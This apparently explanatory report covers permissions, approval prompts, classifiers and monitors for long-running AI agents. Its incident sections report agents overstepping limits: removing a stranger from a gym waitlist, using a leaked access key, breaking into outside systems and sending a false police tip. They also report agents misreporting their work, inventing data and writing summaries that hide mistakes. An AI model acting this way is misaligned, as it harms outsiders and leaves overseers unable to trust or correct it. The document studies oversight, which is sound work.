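**A request the grant allows.** On day 9, the file on the page is damaged, and the agent asks to restore the approved version. The software allows the upload without asking anyone, because the project is on the list, the fingerprint matches, this is the first upload of the day, it costs nothing, and the grant hasn't expired.

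On day 12, the link-checking agent finds that the download doesn't work and asks to upload a new copy. The software blocks the request because the main agent, which may upload files, could only pass on permission to open the page and check the link. The link-checking agent can still report the fault to the main agent, which can restore the file itself.

On day 17, the agent is checking the file size when it notices a column of home addresses in the dataset. The group missed the column before approving the file. The agent asks to take the page offline, but nobody foresaw this request and the grant doesn't cover it, so the software blocks the request and sends a report. The addresses stay online until somebody reads the report.

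The agent was right to refuse under the grant, but the result was bad. A broad role might have included permission to take the page down, but also permission to delete the older projects. A task classifier would probably have withheld permission to take the page down, since the task was to keep it running. Under the elastic model, the group could have put that permission in the envelope, so the agent could get it briefly at a cost.

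The simplest solution is to let the agent replace the page with a notice saying the file is temporarily unavailable, as long as it reports this immediately. A mistaken or hijacked agent could then interrupt the service, but the group could restore the page in a minute. Operators should look for easily reversed actions like this when granting permissions, and should usually let an agent that can publish also stop publishing.

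### Do agents choose the narrower tool?

Even carefully chosen permissions usually leave an agent with some choice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use a less powerful tool when it is good enough. The researchers gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks in areas such as business, healthcare and databases. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three that had broader access, made wider changes or bypassed safeguards. Two language models and human reviewers had checked beforehand that any of the six could complete the task.

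One task was to record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools made the change through the company's personnel system, which validated and logged it. The more powerful tools included one that wrote directly to the employee database and another that used master credentials to change every company directory at once.

The ordinary tools initially returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were below 10%.

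The errors strongly affected whether GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool. It chose one immediately in only five tasks, but it chose one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent that runs for 30 days will inevitably encounter temporary errors.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on a separate test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the tasks were harmless. Training on the right behaviour worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%, but most operators can't retrain the models they use.

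The agents in this study had permission to use all six tools, so they didn't overreach in the strict sense. An operator can prevent the problem entirely by removing the powerful tools. The results matter most when the agent occasionally needs a powerful tool, or when nobody has checked which tools it has.

### Does stating the limits change what agents do?

An operator can also tell the agent which tools are powerful and ask it to avoid them. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried this with the same 544 tasks and eight models. They added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", or an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry after a failure, or both. The agents could still ignore the labels and the instruction.

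The table shows results for three of the models. The first figure is the share of tasks in which the model used a powerful tool at any point, and the second is the share it completed without one.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% / 19% | 16% / 51% | 8% / 12% |
| Labels | 73% / 22% | 10% / 52% | 6% / 15% |
| Instruction | 54% / 40% | 5% / 69% | 2% / 30% |
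| Both | 39% / 51% | 2% / 66% | 3% / 20% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5 tried more of the ordinary tools first but often still used a powerful one in the end. By the original study's measure, its rate fell from 38% to 19%, which greatly overstates the labels' effect. The instruction helped more, and for Qwen3.5 the combination was best. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, didn't reduce over-privileged choices in any model, so the agents were responding to the labels' content.

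The test may overstate how well the instruction works, because the instruction told agents to retry and every ordinary tool worked on the second attempt. In real use, a tool might stay broken all weekend. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem from Qwen3.5. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, so it completed only about 20% of the tasks when it had neither labels nor the instruction. Stopping after one failure is safe, but it would leave the download page offline after a brief network fault.

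Neither study tested the newest models. The second used Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, only to draft the labels. The exact rates will soon be out of date, but it is useful to measure whether any given model avoids a bad choice or only delays it.

Clues about authorisation can also affect more serious behaviour. When Anthropic reran its hacking incidents with altered evidence, Claude Opus 4.7 proceeded much less often when clues showed it lacked authorisation. Claude Mythos 5 had stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The two results aren't directly comparable, because learning that a system is real is different from learning that you have no permission to use it.

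Still, they suggest that operators should state the scope explicitly, and that websites and tools should make their limits easy to recognise. A clear statement takes almost no effort. Agents may still exceed their limits, though much less often, so software still has to enforce the grant.

### Ambiguous goals, wrong refusals and harmless steps that add up

A permission model can't clarify a goal if the people who set it haven't decided what it covers. If the group tells its agent to "look after the dataset", a person could reasonably take that to include answering users' questions, correcting errors or moving the files to a better host. Software might turn the instruction into a list of permissions, but this would only hide the uncertainty about what the group wants.

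It is better to settle the ambiguity when writing the grant. A language model could draft the grant from the goal, and the group could then cross out permissions it doesn't want to give. People will probably find it easier to spot a permission that doesn't belong, such as "change billing settings", than to think of every permission themselves. But they are less likely to notice a missing permission, such as the right to take the page offline.

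Wrong refusals are a more serious practical objection. An operator who has to step in on about a quarter of an agent's tasks, as in Noyan's test, may well give it full access instead. Some of the mistakes in that test happened because a single permission covered every kind of database reading, so no classifier could separate reading a public price list from reading the payroll. That permission accounted for 34% of the remaining unnecessary risk.

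More specific permissions can reduce both kinds of error. Noyan estimated the effect of using a fixed list of recipients, rather than the language model's judgment, to determine when an agent could send external email. Precision would rise from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks missing a needed permission would fall from 21% to 18%. The improvement is modest, but tightening the confidence thresholds had improved one of these figures and worsened the other.

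Parkinson and colleagues suggest that when software refuses an agent's request, it should give the reason and mention any less powerful alternative. An agent that receives only "access denied" may look for another route, as OpenAI's model did when it couldn't reach GitHub. For the download page, the message could say that the agent may restore an approved file but not upload a new one. The reason should be brief, because a hijacked agent could use a detailed explanation to find gaps in the rules.

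Harm that builds up from individually permitted steps is the hardest of these problems, and Surapani and colleagues count it among the main unsolved ones. The elastic model helps with combinations of access, such as reading private files and then publishing, and least autonomy helps when the combination involves several agents. But neither would necessarily stop an agent from copying a customer list one permitted lookup at a time.

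Limiting how often an agent may act helps if the operator knows which actions to count. The grant for the download page limits uploads to 10 a day, which would stop a runaway loop but not a slow change in what the page says. Suppose the group also lets the agent correct up to five words a day without approval. Each correction might look trivial, but after 30 days the agent could have changed 150 words, enough to rewrite the description of the dataset.

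The software should therefore compare each new version with the last one a person approved, rather than with yesterday's page. The agent could still correct five words, but the sixth would need approval, even if it came three weeks later. This works for text because software can easily measure the difference. It is much harder to measure how far a month of emails, payments and small configuration changes has moved from what the operator agreed to.

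## When should an agent stop and ask?

A person could judge whether a month of small changes still matches what the operator agreed to, but only if the agent shows them the right changes. Agents usually do this with an approval prompt, which halts the agent until someone allows or refuses a stated action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally showed one before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users can't start a large task and walk away under this setting.

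### What the 93% figure shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. People who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite the 93% figure when they argue that narrow permissions shift the burden to users, who then approve broad increases to keep the work going.

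The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove fatigue, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. To measure fatigue, Anthropic would need to know how many of the approved actions users would have refused if they had read the requests properly. Anthropic also doesn't say how many users or what period the figure covers, and people who use a coding agent may behave differently from people whose agent sends emails.

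Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. It puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97%, but reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so many of these rejections are probably unrelated to safety. Still, users clearly do say no when they have something worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips permission checks, so the 97% leaves out many actions that people never looked at.

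Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. In each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for, and none of their own work was at risk. A developer protecting her company's database might read more carefully. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which testers were left, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. And Anthropic published the study to justify a new default with fewer prompts. Even so, real reviewers could catch several times more than 13.6% of dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

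### An invented month of prompts

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 17% and 5%, which come from Anthropic's experiment.

Suppose the research group's agent takes 400 actions a day for 30 days. Each day, 300 only read something and 100 change or send something. One of those 100 is bad, meaning that anyone in the group who understood it would refuse it. If the agent has to ask before it changes or sends anything, the group gets 100 prompts a day. At 30 seconds each, answering them takes 50 minutes.

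If the person answering catches 17% of the bad actions in the first 50 prompts each day and 5% of those in the rest, they will catch about three of the 30 bad actions over the month.

The group could instead ask only about the 10 riskiest actions each day. No rule picks these perfectly, so assume that 24 of the 30 bad actions are among them and the other six go ahead without a prompt.

| Rule | Prompts a day | Bad actions shown to a person | Share caught | Bad actions that go ahead |
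|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every change | 100 | 30 | 11% | about 27 |
| Ask about the riskiest, read as before | 10 | 24 | 17% | about 26 |
| Ask about the riskiest, read carefully | 10 | 24 | 50% | 18 |

Removing 90% of the prompts hardly helps unless the person uses the time saved to read the remaining ones more carefully. Ten prompts at two minutes each take only 20 minutes a day, and two minutes is long enough to check what an action would change and whom it would affect. But even the careful reader lets 18 bad actions through, so the group shouldn't rely on prompts to stop anything it can block outright.

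### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an agent belonging to a man named Andrew had removed a stranger from a gym waiting list. They describe it as possibly the first known autonomous cyber attack in Australia (The Next Web, *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*).

In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier retells the ABC's report about Andrew, who found booking gym classes a chore and had given the job to an OpenClaw agent. The agent told him it could book classes much further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked if it was possible to move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this on the person who was first on the list, and the cancellation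 had gone through.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that Andrew, now third, asked the agent to put the other person back, and it answered that it couldn't. It apologised and promised not to touch anyone else's place. Andrew then had it write to the software's provider about the flaw.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) words the request differently and says that Andrew asked the agent to move him up the list. That would make it an instruction to get a result rather than a question seeking information. But people often phrase requests as questions. Someone who asks a receptionist "Could you move me up?" usually hopes that she will. She would look for a cancellation or a second class, but she wouldn't cross out another customer's name. So even if Andrew meant his question as a request, it didn't cover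 what the agent did.

The agent also answered a question about whether something was possible by trying it. Someone lost their place as a result, whether or not the removal was a test. The agent could instead have told Andrew only that the software seemed to lack a check. When an operator asks whether something is possible, an agent should find out by reading or by trying it on something the operator owns, and should ask before trying anything else.

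An approval prompt would probably have prevented the removal, since Andrew tried to undo it as soon as he knew. But his approval wouldn't have made it acceptable, because the place belonged to someone else. For actions like this, the agent should refuse instead of asking, because the prompt goes to the person who benefits.

### Choosing what reaches a person

An operator who wants fewer and better prompts needs a rule for selecting them.

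The most obvious criterion is whether an action can be undone. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 400 actions a day and asked before each irreversible one would ask about three times. However, the rate may be higher in other kinds of work, because almost half of the sample was software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. The researchers also couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy limits.

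A bigger difficulty is that the agent has to know beforehand what it can undo. Andrew's agent didn't discover that the removal was permanent until he asked it to reverse the removal. An agent that isn't sure whether it can undo an action should therefore treat the action as irreversible.

Cost is easier to measure, and a rule such as "ask before spending more than $5" is clear, but it would miss harmful actions that cost nothing, such as removing someone from a waiting list or sending the police a false tip. Under the elastic model from Parkinson and colleagues, the agent asks its owner once, when its access budget runs out, for everything it still needs. This untested design would greatly reduce the number of prompts, but it could interrupt a long, harmless task and let a quick, harmful one finish.

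Under a novelty rule, the agent asks the first time it contacts a new recipient, uses a new site or tries a new kind of action. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the manual for these settings in Claude Code, describes a version of this. The software trusts the remote code repositories that the user's project was linked to when the session began. It treats any linked during the session as external until the user configures them as trusted, so an agent can't extend its own list of safe destinations. A novelty rule also produces fewer prompts over time, as fewer actions are new. Its weakness is that one approval may turn into permanent permission, even though a later email to the same recipient may contain sensitive information, such as home addresses.

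The gym case points to a fourth criterion, the effect on outsiders. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, responded by recommending that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly where third-party services or other users may be involved. Taken literally, this covers almost everything an agent does on the web. The recommendation becomes workable if the agent asks only before it writes to another person, changes something that belongs to them, or uses their time or money.

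The agent may not know whose property it is changing, though. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have been a colleague's.

For most operators, an agent should ask mainly when an action would affect outsiders or can't be undone. Novelty is useful for choosing destinations, and a spending cap can settle most cost questions without a prompt.

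### Can the agent decide when to ask?

Agents already stop on their own to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

Developers also have a commercial reason to discourage questions. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI incident. The second version's training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions and left out exercises in which the model had to accept that it couldn't complete a task. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. Because Anthropic made both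 changes together, this comparison doesn't show what effect the penalty on questions had.

The operator should therefore decide which actions require a question and have software enforce the list. The agent can still ask about anything else.

### Approval by a classifier

A second model can also review actions in place of a person. This is how auto mode works in Claude Code, where it is now the usual setting for interactive sessions:

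1. Reading, searching and editing files inside the project go ahead without review.
2. A classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) checks nearly everything else. Its first stage is a fast filter that errs towards blocking.
3. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines it again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person.

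The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the web pages the agent has read, or the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for an action. By default it blocks more than 20 kinds of action, including destroying data, disabling logs and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic also instructs the classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction, a distinction that Andrew's agent missed.

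Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" might not have meant that the agent could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

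Few people do. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had mostly approved, and its block rate didn't change with session length. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may choose different modes for different kinds of work, and because a model graded the sessions.

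In September 2026, Anthropic reported how the classifier would have handled three of its hacking incidents. All three happened in tests without auto mode, so its researchers ran the classifier on the transcripts.

| Incident | Share of actions the classifier would have denied | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | 66% | Would have stopped it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company it took for its target | 55% | Would have stopped it |
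| An internal research model and unrelated systems | 7% | Might not have prevented harm |

The figure in the third case may be low because the session looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which Anthropic had told the classifier not to block. So a classifier can fail when its instructions exempt the kind of work that goes wrong.

The two successes depend on what the models would have done after a block, which Anthropic tested only to a limited extent. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and the classifier blocked it again, so Anthropic expects the software would soon have asked a person. That helps only if someone is there to answer and reads the request more carefully than Anthropic's testers did.

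### Reading the whole session

Even a careful reviewer can approve every action and still get a result nobody wanted. Suppose that over a week the research group's agent asks to save the addresses of people who have written about the dataset, then to install a mailing program, then to send a test message to the group, and then to tell users about a corrected file. Each request seems reasonable, but together they leave the group running a newsletter that nobody proposed and the recipients never signed up for.

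OpenAI had the same problem with the long-running model that opened pull request 287. It found that individual steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that checks the session as it runs for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

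OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by rerunning a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. When OpenAI published these results in July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

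These results all come from OpenAI, which doesn't report rates, the number of tasks or the number of false alarms. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the reruns, so a quiet session might mean only that nothing went wrong that time. The "low severity" label is also OpenAI's judgement, and it is debatable for one of the examples. The model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

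What a monitor reads also affects what it catches. Anthropic ran a different monitor, which reviews sessions afterwards, on the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly claimed that the situation was a simulation, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning. But in the research model's case, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had described the harm. An operator may therefore need two reviews, one with the reasoning and one without.

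A whole-session monitor also needs something to compare the session with. People examine plans more carefully than single commands, so the group could approve a short plan at the start and have the monitor pause the agent when its work departs from the plan. "Keep the download page running" doesn't include a newsletter, so the monitor could flag this on Tuesday, when the agent asks for a mailing program.

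### If nobody answers

An agent that runs for a month will sometimes ask a question while everyone is asleep or on holiday. Claude Code generally treats silence as a refusal. When it runs unattended in its standard manual mode, it denies any action that needs approval unless the user has approved it in advance. Anthropic also documents a "dontAsk" mode that denies such actions instead of prompting. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions, and if it fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action. If the classifier keeps blocking an unattended agent, Claude Code ends the run.

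Refusing a single action is a sensible default, but ending the whole run can cause problems, for example if the agent has moved only half of the files to a new server. The agent should ask before it starts a step that it can't safely leave unfinished. It could copy all the files first, then ask permission to delete the old ones, so that both servers have a full set if nobody replies.

While it waits, the agent should be free to continue in three situations:

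- **The work doesn't depend on the answer.** It can keep checking the download link while it waits to hear about a new host.
- **The operator approved a fallback in advance.** It can put up a notice in place of the page, for example.
- **The operator agreed that silence means yes for this kind of action.** This suits small, reversible changes to the operator's own property, such as rewording a heading after a day without objections.

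The agent must not introduce the third arrangement itself by writing "I'll go ahead unless I hear from you". The operator should not agree to it for anything that affects outsiders, spends money beyond the budget, uses a new credential or can't be undone. If the server fails on Saturday and the group has named no backup host, the page should stay down until someone answers. If the group can't accept that downtime, it should choose the backup host on Friday.

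A short list of permitted emergency steps is safer than a general exception that lets the agent act whenever waiting would do more harm than acting. Under a general exception, the agent would have to judge the harm itself, and Mythos 5 showed how badly an agent can misread evidence when one interpretation lets it finish its task. The listed steps should all reduce what the agent is doing, such as taking down a page, pausing a service or stopping a payment.

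In each request, the agent should give a deadline and explain what will happen if nobody replies. If the first person doesn't answer, the agent should contact a second. When an answer comes late, such as a Monday reply to a Saturday request, the agent should check that the facts in the request still hold, and ask again if they don't.

An instruction not to ask, like the one MJ Rathbun's operator gave, means that the agent must refuse actions outside its scope instead of requesting approval for them. It doesn't widen the scope. If several requests in a row go unanswered, the agent should assume that nobody is supervising it and do only what the operator has already approved. The expiring access in the elastic model would impose part of this restriction automatically.

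## What do operators fail to learn about their agents' actions?

Approval prompts cover only the actions an agent has to ask about. To learn about its other actions, the operator depends on the agent's own reports, the surrounding software's records, or complaints.

Suppose that on day 6 the research group's agent gives the dataset's mailing list to an outside company that checks whether websites are online. Four different things could keep the group or the people on the list from finding out.

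| Gap | What happens | Who doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent's weekly report covers the page's uptime and leaves out the mailing list | The group |
| False report | The group asks about the list, and the agent replies that it shared nothing | The group, which now has a reason to stop looking |
| Unread record | The log contains the upload, but nobody opens the log | The group, although it could find out in minutes |
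| Late notice | The group finds the upload in week 2 and writes to the people on the list in week 10 | The people on the list |

A more honest agent would reduce omissions and false reports, but it wouldn't make anyone read a log or write to the people on the list.

### A secret kept from the agent's owner

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents in a live test environment. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes eleven cases from the experiment. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program that Luo and Andrew used. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a chat channel and memory files, and could run almost any command. Four used the open model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

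In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed it had not. For example, agents reported deleting confidential information that people could still access. Agents also obeyed people who were not their owners.

Both problems appear in the first case. A researcher called Natalie asked Ash, an agent that belonged to her colleague Chris, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email with the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered a "nuclear" option, which was to reset the whole email account. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked her to confirm.

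Ash then announced that the reset was complete. It had disabled its own mail program and lost access to its mail, but had not properly checked that the password was gone.

Ash stopped to ask before taking an irreversible step, as an agent should, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over the mailbox. The case also shows a cause of omission separate from the agent's own mistakes. An agent that obeys outsiders may keep things from its owner because one of them asked it to.

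OpenClaw filters out some reports by design. Every 30 minutes, it starts the agent to check whether anything needs attention. If the agent decides nothing does, it replies with a fixed code, which the software discards. An owner who hears nothing can't tell whether nothing happened or the agent did something it considered unimportant. Scheduled tasks also failed often during the first part of the study, so silence could mean a task never ran.

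Shapira and colleagues were trying to cause failures, and their set-up ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. They wanted to show that these weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each, and did not try to estimate how often they occur. An agent that only its owner can contact would probably have fewer of these problems, but it could still report that a deletion had worked when it hadn't.

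### Summaries with instructions to hide mistakes

When a task grows too long for a model to process at once, the software can have the model summarise its progress and then continue from the summary. For the rest of the task, the model can't use anything the summary left out unless it can look it up elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. One report covers summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training. Some of them included instructions to hide mistakes in the next stage of the work, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*. One instruction was to be transparent only if asked.

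Mediafax describes two examples. An agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if the user asked. Another agent noticed that the versions of some sources didn't match their labels, and wrote that the next stage shouldn't mention this.

OpenAI detected this kind of instruction in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% while training GPT-6 Astra. A month-long task may need many summaries. If each of 20 summaries had an independent 2.15% chance of containing such an instruction, the chance of at least one would be about 35%. The real figure is probably lower, because these instructions are likely to cluster in tasks that are going badly. Both rates come from training and may not hold for customers' work.

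OpenAI thinks this happened because misleading answers had earned higher rewards in training. That is plausible, since a grader that can't tell an invented figure from a real one will reward an agent that supplies a figure over one that admits it found nothing.

In another of the six reports, a false answer hid overreach. An internal model was looking for income data about a district in California. It tried to register with temporary email addresses, then used an access key that somebody had left in a public GitHub repository. The key worked, but the model still couldn't get the data, so it invented the figures and claimed they came from the website it had been told to use. A user who read only the answer wouldn't have known that the data was invented, or that the model had tried to register and had used someone else's key.

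OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company now tests whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stop them from completing a task. Results on such tests may not match behaviour in real use, because models can recognise the tests. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still useful for comparing models, since those that scored better also tended to behave better in real use.

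### METR's 44 incidents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has collected cases from several companies. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 |
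| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

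Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, ranking overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Using a model makes the grading quick and fairly consistent. But seven of the incidents come from the system card for Opus 4.7, so the model was presumably grading its own behaviour in some of them. Many public descriptions are also short, which would make the grades less certain even if a human assigned them.

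Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had used it.

These numbers aren't rates. They don't show, for example, that agents deceive their users 57% of the time, because METR doesn't know how many tasks agents completed without an incident. METR found more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated, and chose its 18 cases because they seemed the most interesting in a quick review. An AI agent found the public cases by searching through documents, so companies that publish more detailed reports contribute more incidents. Anthropic's 21 entries are therefore poor evidence that its models behave worse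 than others.

The finding that no agent erased its logs needs the most caution, because an agent that did so successfully would be among the least likely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

The total number of incidents is certainly far higher than 44. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some of these happened in tests that deliberately provoked misbehaviour, and most aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. The figure doesn't give a rate either, but it suggests the public has seen only a small part of what the companies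 are investigating.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

METR's conclusion depends on somebody examining the records, and Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how much work this can take.

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the transcripts of cyber security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Willison (2026) quotes a total of 141,006 runs, six of which contained the three incidents that Anthropic announced on 30 July, including the malicious PyPI package. That is about one run in 23,500, so somebody reading transcripts at random would almost certainly have given up before finding an incident.

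There were too many transcripts for people to read, so Anthropic used an AI agent to search them. The search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff found these in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation. The missed tests included a fourth incident, which nobody at Anthropic had known about for about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been unable to abort its task and had broken into other organisations' systems.

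Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cyber security. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work. Some would have needed far more than a minute, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Model reviewers are much faster, but the Mythos 5 transcript showed that an agent's reasoning can mislead them.

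The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run a search of this size, and that duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that rarely checks its records therefore has fewer incidents to report, which discourages checking.

Most operators have far fewer records but also far less time to review them. An agent that takes 400 actions a day produces 12,000 log entries in 30 days. Reading them at ten seconds each would take the research group about 33 hours, which is probably longer than it would have taken to maintain the download page by hand.

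None of the organisations whose systems the models entered in the three incidents from July had detected the activity, The Record reports, and one had not yet heard from Anthropic when the company published its account. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected.

### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic published the results of its large search on 9 September but didn't discover the tip until 28 September, according to a police statement reported by The Pulse of NH. The search may have missed the tip because it was for break-ins to computer systems, and a reviewer looking for those could easily pass over a short message typed into a public form. The transcript also may not have been among the 481 million searched.

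Anthropic told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. On 9 October, the police issued a statement and Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the tip alongside other incidents.

The police also had a record of the tip. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that they found it in the website's files after Anthropic told them about it. Until then they had no reason to look for it, and nothing in the message identified an AI company as the sender.

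In their statement, the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Anthropic didn't notice the tip for 72 days, then took another nine to tell the police. According to The Indian Express, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, responded that companies must disclose such incidents "immediately". Even if Anthropic had told the police within an hour of finding the tip, they would have known only nine days sooner. Those days could still matter a great deal in another case, for instance if detectives were already following up a false lead.

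In other recent incidents, discovery took anywhere from 10 days to about seven months. The dates for OpenAI come from Mediafax and TRT Haber.

| Incident | When it happened | Time until the company found it | When the company published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | About seven months | 9 September |
| OpenAI model invents income data | 15 May | 10 days | 16 September |
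| GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries hide mistakes | Training that ended on 30 May | At least 40 days | 16 September |
| Unreleased Astra model writes instructions to ignore its developer | 18 July | 22 days | 16 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | 18 July | 72 days | 9 October |

OpenAI knew about the invented data for almost four months before it published the case. Mediafax reports that the new framework should speed up publication, even when OpenAI hasn't fully worked out the cause or the fix. The delay in this case mostly affected researchers and the public, whereas in Philadelphia a particular police department needed to know.

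These companies have monitoring systems and staff whose job is to look for such behaviour. A small firm with one agent and no monitoring might not learn of it until the police contact them.

### Concealment, memory, summaries or nobody looking

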